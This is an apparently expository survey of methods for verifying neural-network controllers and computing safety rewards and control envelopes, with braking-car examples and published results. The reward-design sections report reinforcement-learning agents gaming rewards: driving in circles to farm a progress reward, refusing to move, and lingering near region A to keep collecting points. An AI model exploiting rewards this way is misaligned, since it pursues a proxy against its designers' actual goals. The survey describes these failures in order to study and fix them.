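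Fanoos relies on abstract interpretation, which calculates with sets of inputs instead of single ones. Each set is a box, with one interval for each input variable. A typical unit in a network adds up weighted inputs and applies a function that never decreases. The smallest possible sum uses the lower end of each interval with a positive weight and the upper end of each interval with a negative weight. The largest sum uses the opposite ends. Applying the function to these two sums gives lower and upper bounds on the unit's output. Repeating this layer by layer produces a box that contains every output the network can give for the input box, so a finite calculation covers infinitely many inputs.

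To answer a question, Fanoos takes these steps:

1. Divide the input ranges into boxes and compute an output box for each.
2. Discard every box in which nothing can match the question.
3. Split the remaining boxes along their longest side, relative to the full range of that input, and test the pieces. Stop when every side is shorter than a chosen fraction of its range.
4. Merge neighbouring boxes that together form a larger box.
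5. For each box, find the named conditions that hold everywhere in it, and prefer those that fail just outside it.
6. Select conditions that together cover all the boxes, and list them by the share of the volume they cover. If no named condition fits a box, print its numerical ranges.

The user can then request a more or less abstract answer. Fanoos changes its settings, such as the smallest box size, and searches again. The user can also exclude a condition or return to an earlier answer.

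Bayani and Mitsch tested Fanoos on two models. One was a reinforcement learning policy with seven inputs that balances a pole made of two hinged segments on a moving cart. The other was a polynomial that predicts processor usage. In one session, the user asked when the pole controller applies a high torque while the first segment is turning slowly. Fanoos listed 32 alternatives, then reduced them to three when the user asked for a more abstract answer.

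In the main experiment, a program generated over 130 such interactions at random. After a request for more abstraction, the median number of alternatives in the answer fell by 2.5 for the pole and by 7.5 for the processor model. Requests for more detail had the opposite effect. The level of detail therefore changed as requested. No people took part, so the experiment does not show whether the answers help an engineer understand a controller. Bayani and Mitsch also did not test whether the answers are precise enough for a safety proof.

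### Which way a description may err

A description can support a safety proof only if it includes every output the network can give. That is, each situation and the action the network chooses in it must together satisfy Pᵢ and Qᵢ for at least one i. A safety proof for the envelope then also covers the network.

Fanoos meets this requirement because its approximations only add cases. The output boxes may be larger than the true set of outputs, and the named conditions may extend beyond the boxes they describe. A description that includes too much may make a true safety claim impossible to prove, but it does not make a false one provable.

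A description based on samples can leave cases out. Suppose a network brakes at every distance between 60 and 70 m except from 63.4 to 63.6 m, where it accelerates at 2 m/s². An engineer who tests only whole metres would conclude that it always brakes and could then prove this false description safe. At 20 m/s, half a second of that acceleration followed by full braking takes more than 65 m, so the real car could cross the line.

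Fanoos uses sampling to answer questions that contain the word "usually", such as "when do you usually brake?" This leaves out rare cases that would clutter the answer, but the answer is no longer guaranteed.

### A description that is too coarse

An invented network for the braking car shows how a description can include too much. To keep the arithmetic short, the speed is always 20 m/s and the only input is the distance d to the line in metres. The network has two hidden units,

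h₁ = max(0, d − 62) and h₂ = max(0, d − 66),

and its output is the acceleration a = −4 + h₁ − h₂, limited to the car's range of −4 to 2 m/s². It brakes fully up to 62 m, brakes less as the distance grows, and holds its speed from 66 m onward. It never accelerates. Holding speed for one cycle and then braking takes 60 m, so every action it chooses between 62 and 70 m is safe.

For the interval from 62 to 70 m, the box calculation puts h₁ between 0 and 8 and h₂ between 0 and 4. The output is therefore between −8 and 4, which the limits reduce to between −4 and 2. The upper value combines h₁ at 70 m with h₂ at 66 m or less, although the car cannot be at both distances at once. The safety proof fails because this description allows full acceleration at 62 m. Splitting the interval once is enough to fix the proof.

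| Distance to the line | Accelerations in the description | Most distance any of them needs | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 to 70 m | −4 to 2 m/s² | 65.375 m | Fails, because the car may be only 62 m away |
| 62 to 66 m | −4 to 0 m/s² | 60 m | Succeeds |
| 66 to 70 m | −4 to 2 m/s² | 65.375 m | Succeeds |

The last description still allows accelerations that the network never chooses, but they are safe at that distance, so no further splitting is necessary.

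Splitting takes a lot of computation when a network has many inputs. Dividing each of the pole controller's seven input ranges into eight parts would produce 8⁷ boxes, or about two million. Fanoos avoids much of this work by splitting only boxes that might match the question, but a network that takes camera images has thousands of inputs. In 2024, Mitsch still listed extracting a control envelope from a network as an open challenge.

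### Replacing the network with a simpler program

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) search for a short program that behaves like the trained network and is simple enough to verify, instead of analyzing the network's interior. The user specifies the program's form, for example a weighted sum of the inputs. A random search then adjusts the weights to bring the program's actions close to the network's, with a large penalty for reaching an unsafe state. For a pendulum balanced upright, with angle η and angular velocity ω, this produced the program −12.05η − 5.87ω.

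A solver then looks for a polynomial E that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next. If it finds one, E ≤ 0 is an invariant and the program is safe indefinitely. If it finds none, the algorithm tries again with a smaller set of starting states. It then writes further programs for the starting states still uncovered and joins all the programs with if-statements.

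Zhu and colleagues point out that this proof does not apply to the network, which may act differently from the program. They therefore use the program as a shield that takes over whenever the network's action would break the invariant. The later system REVEL also uses a shield this way.

They tested the method on 15 control tasks, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven tasks the network never failed and the shield never intervened. In the other eight the network failed between 8 and 371 times without the shield, and the shield prevented every failure. The table shows five of these eight tasks, and its last column gives the average number of steps until the system settled.

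| Task | Failures without shield | Interventions | Added computing time | Steps to settle, shielded network / program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 10% | 44 / 59 |
| Pole on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 6% | 681 / 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 5% | 146 / 514 |
| Eight cars in a row | 40 | 1,080 | 6% | 39 / 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21% | 694 / 1,135 |

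The program alone was slower in every task, which is a good reason to keep the network. Even the oscillator's 93,703 interventions were less than 2% of its five million decisions. A new shield also takes little time to compute. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole on the cart by 15 cm, they found one in four minutes, whereas training networks of that size took at least 25 minutes.

The proofs cover a model that approximates the differential equations in steps of 0.01 seconds, so they leave out the motion between steps, which a dL proof includes.

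### Decision trees

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of comparisons, such as whether the speed exceeds 18 m/s. Each path through the tree is a rule with its own Pᵢ and Qᵢ, so a tree is much easier to verify than a network. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a tree to imitate a network. VIPER runs the current tree, records what the network would do in each state the tree reaches, and trains the next tree on all the records so far. It gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward.

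The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and performed as well as the networks. For a simplified game of Pong, the verifier found a case in which the tree loses. After Bastani and colleagues lengthened the paddle slightly, they could prove that the tree never loses. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they proved safety for only ten steps, using a linear approximation of the motion.

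A ten-step check can miss some faults. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined six tree-based policies for the same task, three of them made with VIPER. All six had nearly the highest possible average reward and passed a ten-step check, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. As with other reachability tools, a failure to prove safety can be a false alarm, but two of the VIPER trees did fail in simulation, one of them from only 12 of 100 million random starting states.

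VESPA uses the verifier's counterexamples for further training. It traces each violation back to earlier states and starts half of the new training episodes there. In a task where a weak car must swing back and forth to escape a valley, 53 of 60 training runs ended with a tree that provably gets the car to the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. Without the counterexamples, 46 did, so most of the success came from repeated training and checking. For the pole on a cart, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but the average reward fell from 496 to 423.

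In VESPA the tree is the controller, so the proof applies to it directly. If the network stays in control, a proof about a tree that imitates it has the same gap as a proof about Zhu and colleagues' programs. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) closes the gap by converting the network into an equivalent tree. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) instead verified trees that imitate the networks of several cooperating agents, and used random tests to check the networks. The results for the networks differed from those for the trees by less than 0.6 percentage points. Random tests give statistical evidence, so they could miss a fault as rare as the one in the VIPER tree.

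### Explanations that only sound right

An explanation of a network can be convincing but wrong. A common kind of explanation names the inputs that decided an output. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) call such a set of inputs sufficient if fixing them keeps the network's decision the same however the other inputs vary within a given range. In one small example, a network with three inputs chooses between two classes. When the second and third inputs are fixed and the first varies from 0 to 1, the score of the chosen class stays between 46 and 55 and the other score between 15 and 22. The chosen class therefore always scores higher, which proves that the two fixed inputs are sufficient.

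Bassan and colleagues compared their method with two popular sampling-based methods and found that the sampled explanations were insufficient in most cases. To make the proofs faster, they merged similar units into a smaller network whose output range always contains the original output, so an explanation that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. They tested classifiers, which assign inputs to categories. For a controller, such an explanation would cover only a single decision and would not show whether that decision is safe.

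A correct explanation may still be useless to a person. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that deep VIPER trees give a rule for every action but are too large for people to follow. Rieder and colleagues keep their explanations small by answering only the question asked. Suppose a vehicle is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed. The program shows that the vehicle would reach position 5 next, and that even braking from there would lead to a collision within two steps. This explains why the shield blocks the action, but not why the network proposed it.

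## 2023: rewards computed from the proved model

Engineers usually write the safety part of a reward by hand, but Qian and Mitsch compute it from the controller monitor. The proved model therefore also guides the network's training, whereas rules extracted from a finished network can't change what it learned.

### Penalties that come too late

The simplest safety reward is a penalty for a collision, such as the −1,000 for passing the stop line. Suppose the braking car is 62 m from the line at 20 m/s, accelerates fully for half a second and then brakes fully. It crosses the line about four seconds after it starts braking, during its eighth braking decision. The penalty therefore comes after eight correct decisions, and the learning algorithm needs many such crashes to work out that the mistake was the earlier decision to accelerate. Until the first crash, the agent has no information about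 the danger.

A huge penalty also makes the value of a state hard to estimate. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) sets the penalty for a collision at speed v to 1,000 · (v² + 0.5). At the top speed of 6 m/s this is 36,500, whereas the penalty for standing still is 4 per step. Values therefore change abruptly near a collision, so the paper splits the value function into a collision part and an efficiency part, each of which varies more smoothly.

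Some designers give an earlier warning by adding a penalty that grows as the time to collision falls. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes several such rewards. But time to collision doesn't account for braking distance. A car 62 m from the line at 20 m/s and a car 124 m away at 40 m/s would both reach it in 3.1 s. The first needs 50 m to stop, so it can stop before the line, but the second needs 200 m and cannot.

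Hand-written rewards can also favour the wrong behaviour. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined rewards from published research on self-driving cars. For nine of these rewards, they could compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. The crash earned a higher total reward under seven of the nine. Even under the most cautious of the nine, driving would score higher than staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

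Of the 19 publications in the survey, 13 rewarded behaviour that merely tends to accompany good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or overtaking. An agent can pursue these rewards instead of the real goal, for example by driving in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. A heavier collision penalty can create another problem, because an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper size as the policy improves.

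### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide the agent towards its goal. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that the agent cannot exploit by driving in circles. As Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains, the designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, and adds

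F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor of the learning problem. Over a run of n steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted sum of the added rewards is

γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero at the end, or the run continues forever with a bounded potential, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount depends on the starting state but not on the policy, so a policy that is best with the added rewards is also best without them.

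The theorem holds for bad rewards as well as good ones, so potential-based shaping preserves a bad reward's faults. It adds the same constant to the values of the cautious and the bolder braking policy, so the bolder one still has the higher value, even though it sometimes crosses the line.

Shaping of this kind can therefore only change how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora proved that in Q-learning it has the same effect as using Φ as the initial estimate of future reward, so a badly chosen potential can slow learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that it sped up learning only marginally on a humanoid robot, although the shaping terms were easier to tune than ordinary ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterized all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

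### From yes or no to a number

The controller monitor can warn before a collision because it calculates whether the car will still be able to stop after the proposed action, but it outputs only yes or no. *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Qian and Mitsch, 2023) translates the monitor formula piece by piece into a safety margin, a number that is positive for an accepted action and negative for a rejected one.

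| Part of the monitor | Safety margin |
|---|---|
| p ≥ 0 or p > 0 | The value of p |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two margins |
| not φ | The margin of φ with its sign reversed |
| p = 0 | −\|p\|, but an "and" ignores this part when p is exactly 0 |

The exception for equations matters because a satisfied equation has a margin of zero. Without it, that zero would be the smallest margin in an "and" whenever the other conditions hold, and would hide how well they hold. The monitor for the braking car contains such equations, for example x⁺ = x.

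Qian and Mitsch prove that the monitor accepts the action if the margin is positive and rejects it if the margin is negative. A margin of exactly zero also determines the result if the formula's inequalities are all strict or all non-strict, but if the formula mixes the two, the monitor could either accept or reject the action.

If the monitor consists of the distance condition alone, the braking car's margin under the definition is the distance left minus the distance needed. At 20 m/s and 62 m from the stop line, this is about −3.4 m for full acceleration, +2 m for constant speed and +12 m for full braking. The table compares this monitor with two fuller ones. One adds the limits −4 ≤ a ≤ 2, and the other is the paper's monitor, with the stop line treated as a speed limit of zero.

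| Action | Distance condition alone | With acceleration limits | Monitor from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full acceleration | −3.4 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Constant speed | +2 | +2 | −3.4 |
| Full braking | +12 | 0 | +3.4 |

With the acceleration limits included, full braking gets zero because a = −4 lies exactly on the lower limit, so the safest action now has a smaller margin than holding speed.

The paper's monitor allows a free choice of acceleration only if the car has room for a full cycle of maximum acceleration, which takes 65.4 m here. Below that distance it requires full braking, so it rejects constant speed as strongly as acceleration. The margin of +3.4 for braking measures how far the car is inside the braking zone. At 55 m and the same speed, the margin would be +10.4, although the car is closer to danger. So the sign of a margin is reliable, but its size depends on how the engineer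 wrote the model.

### Rescaling the margin

A monitor can mix metres, metres per second and metres per second squared, and the "smaller of the two" rule compares them as if they had the same unit. Qian and Mitsch correct for this with scaling functions C that satisfy C(0) = 0 and otherwise keep the sign of their input. One of their examples cubes negative margins, which turns −3.4 into about −39. Cubing also weakens the penalty for small violations, since it turns −0.5 into −0.125.

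A scaling function can also apply to only some terms, such as those about speed. In one example, exceeding the speed limit by 2 m/s counts as −8, while driving 8 m/s below it counts as −2. Scaling preserves each term's sign, so the minimum or maximum of the terms still has the right sign.

Adding the whole margin to the reward would make the braking car overly cautious. If it brakes fully from 62 m, its margin on the distance condition stays at 12 m while it brakes and after it stops, so it could stand 12 m short of the line and collect 12 points every half second. The basic version of the method, the logical constraint reward, therefore adds the margin only when it is negative.

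Small violations need an extra deduction. If the agent loses 1 point for each half second but only 0.1 for an action that violates the monitor by 0.1 m, it gains by taking that action when doing so saves half a second. Qian and Mitsch recommend also subtracting an amount as large as the worst goal-oriented reward the agent can get for a single step. In their experiments this amount was 1.

### The speed limit experiments

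Qian and Mitsch tested the method in LongiControl, a simulator for a vehicle that accelerates and brakes but does not steer. The agent picks an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s² every 0.1 s. The speed limit is 50 km/h for the first 250 m, 80 km/h up to 500 m, 40 km/h up to 750 m and 50 km/h after that. The simulator's own reward penalizes slow driving, energy use, sudden changes in acceleration and speeding. They replaced the speeding penalty with rewards computed from a proved model of a train protection system.

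They used two rules. Under the "before" rule, the vehicle must meet a new limit before it begins. Under the "by the end" rule, the vehicle has to meet each limit only by the end of that limit's stretch. They included this deliberately odd rule to test whether changing the model would change what the agent learns.

| Reward from the monitor | Rule | Epochs until training converged | Violations after training |
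|---|---|---|---|
| Negative margins only | Before | 1,250 | Some agents, when a lower limit was coming up |
| Negative margins only | By the end | 1,750 | None |
| Speed terms rescaled | By the end | 3,000 | On entering the 40 km/h stretch |
| Potential-based | By the end | 2,250 | None |

Training with the original reward took about 3,000 epochs, so three of the four variants converged faster. These training times are not directly comparable, because training with the original reward used a learning rate ten times as high and the agents were maximizing different quantities. The agent trained on the original reward scored best on that reward. The others generally stayed further below the speed limit.

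Rescaling changed behaviour most clearly. The agent trained with rescaled rewards aimed for 80 km/h at the end of the 80 km/h stretch, as the odd rule encouraged, and was then too fast for the next stretch. Qian and Mitsch conclude that the computed rewards generally maintained the safety of the hand-tuned reward. The experiments therefore suggest that computing rewards reduces design work more than it improves safety, and someone still has to choose the scaling.

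The potential-based variant departs from the 1999 theorem because its potential depends on the previous action and it sets γ to 1. The theorem covers it only if the state records everything the potential needs and training does not discount later rewards. If the theorem did apply exactly, the new term could not serve the purpose of the speeding penalty it replaced, because the best policy would be the one that is best for speed, energy and comfort alone.

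### A reward is not a proof

Even with a perfect safety margin, the agent can still violate the monitor, because rare violations barely lower the average reward that training maximizes. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt et al., 2023) likewise notes that reward engineering does not guarantee safe behaviour. Qian and Mitsch suggest adding a shield to deal with the remaining violations. The two methods work well together, since a good reward should reduce how often the shield has to act.

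Mitsch also proposes using the margin after training, by comparing typical margins recorded in simulation with those on the real machine. If the real margins are smaller, the machine may be operating under conditions the simulator did not include, and engineers could find this out before the monitor rejects anything.

### Rewards from temporal logic

The rule of taking the smaller or larger margin comes from temporal logics, including signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits to "always" and "eventually". STL's own margin, called robustness, is the smallest margin at any moment in the period for "always" and the largest for "eventually".

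Robustness measures what has happened so far, whereas the controller monitor predicts what an action will lead to. If the braking car accelerates fully for half a second from 62 m, it is still 51.75 m short of the line, so the robustness of "always short of the line" is 51.75 so far, even though the car can no longer stop in time. In dGL, the proof produces the conditions needed to predict this. An engineer could instead add the stopping distance to the STL formula, but Mitsch points out that such predictive conditions take careful manual work.

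STL is better suited to tasks with several stages and deadlines. But the reward then depends on the past, while standard learning algorithms assume that the current state is enough. A reward machine solves this by tracking which stage the agent has reached and basing the reward on it. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) had already used a similar monitor to give partial credit for subtasks.

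*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses STL formulas to trigger stage changes. On a 12 × 12 grid where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, agents trained this way needed 27 steps on average, compared with 926 for agents trained the ordinary way. On a 7 × 7 grid there was almost no difference.

Another of their tasks shows that a reward machine can have loopholes too. A cart had to balance a pole while moving to region A and then to region B. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 in B. Some agents stayed near A and collected 2 points per step. Someone had to notice this before it could be fixed. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added an STL formula that ends the episode if the cart stays on A's side for 300 steps in a row, and in all ten training runs the agent then learned to reach B.

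Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, build the machine automatically from an STL formula. They prove that a policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. This is stronger than any result about the speed limit rewards, but nobody can observe an expected return exactly. They evaluated their policies on 100 episodes at a time, and 100 successes out of 100 show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%.

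Bozkurt and colleagues compared their method with agents that received STL robustness as the reward and had some memory of the past, using five simulated control tasks. On a specification without deadlines, the new method satisfied the formula more often in four of the five tasks. When a 30-step deadline was added, the other agents did much worse, while the new method stayed at or near the optimum. A version of the method that scored each condition as only true or false satisfied the formula about as often as the graded version, but usually with smaller margins.

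A third method avoids memory altogether. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, turn the formula into a tube, a region that moves and changes shape over time. Any path that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. For a tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward is

k · (r(t) − |x − c(t)|),

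where k > 0 is a scaling factor. It is positive inside the tube and highest at the centre. Rewarding a large margin does not make this agent timid, because the centre itself moves towards the goal. But the method treats the machine's motion as unknown, so it provides no proof that the machine can stay in the tube.

### Rewards from liveness proofs

The controller monitor only identifies which actions are safe, so Qian and Mitsch still needed hand-written rewards for making progress. They proposed, as future work, generating these rewards from liveness proofs. Mitsch later described two ways to do this, one for each kind of liveness proof.

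Some liveness proofs contain a finite strategy. For the braking car, one such strategy is to hold 20 m/s for half a second and then brake fully for five seconds, which stops the car 2 m short of the line. An agent could first imitate this strategy and then improve on it with reinforcement learning.

Other proofs use a function that measures progress. For the car, this could be the time the strategy still needs, which starts at 5.5 s and falls by 0.5 s per cycle. The agent would earn extra reward whenever it reduced this time faster than the proof requires. Using the negative of the progress function as a potential Φ would guide the agent without changing which policy is best.

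Mitsch still listed this as an open challenge in 2024. Mitsch's research group, ProVE-Lab, lists selected publications up to 2025, and none of them is on it, though other groups may have tried it. The group's page lists Qian's topic as actor-critic learning with stability proofs, which is closely related because such proofs often rely on a function that decreases over time.

Two earlier systems are similar. Kopylov and colleagues rewarded their off-road vehicle for approaching target points taken from the formal description of a waypoint, but they chose the distance formula themselves rather than deriving it from a proof. CLAPS works in the opposite direction, learning its decreasing function during training and then using it as the proof.

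## 2023 to 2025: computing the safe limits automatically

Monitors, shields and rewards based on dL all need a control envelope with correct guards. People usually derived these guards by hand, as in the braking proof. CESAR, a program released as a preprint in 2023 and published in 2024, computes them. Kabra and colleagues built it because engineers are good at listing a machine's possible actions and describing its motion, but find it much harder to work out exactly when each action is safe, and most first designs are wrong.

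### Filling in the blanks

The engineer gives CESAR a model in the standard shape, with blanks in place of the invariant and the guards:

assumptions ∧ ☐ → [((?☐₁; action₁ ∪ … ∪ ?☐ₙ; actionₙ); motion)∗] safe

For the braking car, the actions are a := A and a := −B. A solution must make the formula valid, with the first blank as the loop invariant, and leave at least one action available in every state that satisfies the invariant.

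These two requirements are easy to meet. If the engineer writes "false" in the first blank, the theorem is true but covers no states. It is harder to find a solution that forbids as little as possible. Kabra and colleagues therefore rank solutions by how many states the invariant covers and, if the invariants are equal, by how many actions the guards allow.

The best solution comes from a game in which Demon plays the controller and Angel decides how long each cycle lasts:

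I = [((action₁ ∩ … ∩ actionₙ); motion)∗] safe

Gᵢ = [actionᵢ; motion] I

The condition I is true in exactly the states from which a perfect controller could keep the machine safe forever. The guard Gᵢ allows an action if the machine is certain to be in such a state at the next decision. Kabra and colleagues prove that no other solution is better.

These formulas cannot serve as a monitor, because the car would have to solve a game of unlimited length in every cycle. CESAR therefore searches for a plain arithmetic formula that is equivalent to I. If it cannot find one, it uses a formula that implies I, which is safe but may exclude some states unnecessarily.

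### One fallback action forever

CESAR makes the game easier to solve by restricting what Demon may do. A restricted Demon wins from fewer states, so the resulting invariant can be too small, but the machine can be kept safe from every state in it.

In the simplest restriction, Demon picks one action and keeps it forever. This removes the loop, because ordering full braking in every cycle produces the same motion as ordering it once and never changing it. For the car, the remaining formula is

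[a := −B; {x′ = v, v′ = a & v ≥ 0}] e − x > 0.

CESAR now uses symbolic execution, applying the axioms of dGL to remove the program constructs one at a time. It replaces the differential equation with its solution, so the formula requires e − x > vt − Bt²/2 for every time t until the car stops. Quantifier elimination turns this into e − x > v²/2B, the invariant J of the braking proof. The same procedure, applied to one cycle of acceleration, then produces the guard G of that proof.

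One fallback action is enough here because accelerating never saves a car that braking cannot save. In other problems the right fallback depends on the state. In one test problem, a sled slides towards a wall and can swerve left or right. CESAR accepts a position if either swerving left forever or swerving right forever is safe.

### When the controller has to switch

Some states are safe only if the controller changes its action at the right time. Kabra and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that moves at a constant speed V and can go only left or down. It is in a horizontal corridor with a dead end on the left, and an endless side passage leads down before the dead end. If the robot is to the right of this passage, neither action is safe forever, because going down hits the corridor wall and going left hits the dead end. The robot has to go left until it reaches the passage, then turn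 down.

The controller does not know exactly when it will next run, so in CESAR's game Demon chooses an action and a duration θ, and gets its next turn at some time between θ and θ + T. The robot can therefore travel up to VT further than planned. If the passage is 2R wide, the plan works only if VT < 2R.

For example, take a passage 2 m wide and decisions up to half a second apart. At 1 m/s the robot moves at most 0.5 m between decisions, so it always gets a chance to turn. At 5 m/s it could move 2.5 m and miss the passage completely. CESAR derives this condition and includes it in the invariant:

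(y > −R ∧ |x| < R) ∨ (VT < 2R ∧ x > −R ∧ |y| < R)

Here x increases to the right, y increases downward, and the origin is the centre of the junction. The first half describes the side passage and the second half describes the corridor, without the dead end. The guard for going left is x > −R + VT. The slow robot may therefore continue left until it is 0.5 m past the centre of the junction.

CESAR finds such plans by adding one switch at a time. It starts with the states that are safe under a single action, then adds the states from which one timed action leads into that set, and so on. The search stops when a round adds no new states, because no later round can add any either. For the corridor, the second round adds nothing. A model of a power station needs two switches because the station may have to store energy, deliver its quota before a deadline, and then go back to charging.

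A fallback controller usually has to bring the machine to a state where it can stop safely, and a limited number of switches is enough for that. It is not enough for a car that has to circle a race track at constant speed, because the car must keep steering forever.

### Proving that the envelope is as large as possible

If another switch adds nothing, there could still be a better strategy with infinitely many switches. To rule this out, CESAR's method examines the dual game, which is the same game from Angel's side:

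assumptions ∧ ¬I → ⟨((action₁ ∩ … ∩ actionₙ); motion)∗⟩ ¬safe

This formula is valid if Angel can force a violation from every state outside the invariant, whatever the controller does. The invariant then contains every state from which some controller could keep the system safe.

The proof has to cover every way a controller might mix its actions. Kabra and colleagues simplify the proof by comparing two copies of the machine, one restricted to a single action and the other free to choose. If the restricted copy always does at least as well on some measure of safety, the proof only has to consider that one action.

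The braking car's slack shows why this works. A car 45 m from the line at 20 m/s needs 50 m to stop, so its slack is −5 m. Full braking keeps the slack constant and acceleration reduces it, so no sequence of the two can raise it, and the car will overshoot the line by at least 5 m.

### Eight test problems

Kabra and colleagues tested CESAR on eight problems, some of them from earlier publications. KeYmaera X then checked each result separately.

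| Problem | Synthesis | Check | Optimal | Switching needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train that must stop in time | 14 s | 9 s | Yes | No |
| Sled that must avoid a wall | 20 s | 8 s | Yes | No |
| Car at a traffic light about to turn red | 49 s | 44 s | Yes | No |
| Parachutist with a speed limit | 46 s | 8 s | No | No |
| Vehicle that steers around an obstacle | 26 s | 9 s | No | No |
| Cooling system with a discharge limit | 49 s | 20 s | Yes | Yes |
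| Robot in a corridor | 20 s | 8 s | Yes | Yes |
| Power station with a quota | 26 s | 17 s | Yes | Yes |

The prover confirmed that all eight envelopes are safe. The claim that six are optimal rests on tests that the researchers computed by hand.

The two remaining problems have differential equations whose solutions quantifier elimination cannot handle. The parachutist's speed obeys v′ = g − rv², where g is gravity and r is air resistance, and the solution contains hyperbolic functions. CESAR instead uses Pegasus, a program that generates differential invariants. Pegasus finds, in effect, that a person falling more slowly than the terminal speed √(g/r) stays below it. The resulting guard allows opening the parachute only if the terminal speed with an open parachute is below the limit and the person is not yet falling faster than that terminal speed.

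This guard is safe but too strict. If the limit is 7 m/s and the open parachute's terminal speed is 5 m/s, a person falling at 6 m/s could open the parachute and slow down without breaking the limit, but the guard forbids this.

Quantifier elimination also limits the size of the problems CESAR can solve. CESAR simplifies formulas after almost every step to delay their growth. The steering problem took 26 seconds with simplification and was still unfinished after 20 minutes without it. Simplification also shortened the final formulas for the other seven problems by 5% to 92%.

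Even then, the output can be hard for a person to review. For the traffic light, Kabra and colleagues had to define 16 recurring conditions to explain the two guards. A computer can evaluate such a formula quickly, but an engineer would have trouble noticing an unintended restriction in it.

### From one template to arbitrary games

CESAR accepts only safety requirements, a finite list of actions and a controller that runs at least once every T seconds. It cannot compute the more permissive braking envelope, which lets the controller pick any acceleration between −B and A, and it cannot ensure that the car eventually reaches the line.

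One way to handle more general games is to start from a person's proof. Bohrer and Platzer (2020), in *Constructive Hybrid Games*, designed a version of dGL in which each proof that a player can win corresponds to a program that plays the winning strategy. In their example, a car must stop exactly at a given point without passing it, even though its opponent chooses the length of each cycle. But a person usually has to help find the proof, and the result is a single strategy instead of an envelope.

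*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extended automatic synthesis to all games that dGL can express. The method builds a subvalue map, which attaches to every part of the program a formula describing states from which the controller can still win the rest of the game. The controller may enter a part only if that part's formula is true. For the braking car, the map attaches the guard G to a := A, and the invariant J to both a := −B and the choice between the two assignments.

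A subvalue map can be correct and still leave the controller stuck. For example, someone could replace the formula for a := −B with "false". The map would still never allow a losing move. But a car 62 m from the line at 20 m/s would have no permitted action, since G forbids acceleration and the altered formula forbids braking. The 2025 paper therefore adds conditions that link each formula to those of neighbouring parts:

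- Where the controller chooses between two branches, the formula for the choice must imply that at least one branch's formula is true.
- Where the environment chooses, it must imply that both are true.
- If the environment decides how often a loop repeats, the loop's formula must be an invariant that implies the goal.
- If the controller decides, the map must always allow some way to leave the loop after finitely many repetitions and reach the goal.

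A map that meets these conditions is called inductive. Kabra and colleagues prove that a controller following an inductive map can always still win by continuing to follow it. For a safety requirement, this means the controller always has a safe action available. For a goal such as reaching a destination, it means only that the controller can still get there. A badly trained controller could keep circling inside the envelope, because the map allows any finite number of repetitions and sets no deadline.

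A most permissive inductive map exists for every game, but its formulas may contain whole games, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such formulas are true. The synthesis algorithm therefore uses only polynomial equations and inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not", which a computer can check in polynomial time. It works backwards from the goal. At each loop it guesses an invariant, computes formulas for the body of the loop, and checks that the guess fits them. A wrong guess slows the algorithm down but cannot make the result unsafe.

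The algorithm can test whether a map is optimal by computing a second map for the environment, with the opposite goal. If the two formulas for each part together cover every state, neither player's winning states can be extended.

### What the extension can and cannot solve

The new method solved five problems that do not fit CESAR's template.

| Problem | New difficulty | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train with event-triggered control | The controller decides when to intervene | 23 s |
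| Vehicle on an endless track | It must change direction infinitely often | 233 s |
| Surgical robot | The controller picks any damping factor from zero upward | 168 s |
| Highway driving | The car ahead may brake suddenly | 91 s |
| Robot with a destination | It must arrive and avoid unsafe states | 21 s |

The event-triggered train needed a carefully written model, because a controller that may interrupt the motion at any time could "win" by interrupting so often that time never gets past a certain moment. Kabra and colleagues prevent this by requiring at least one unit of time to pass in each round.

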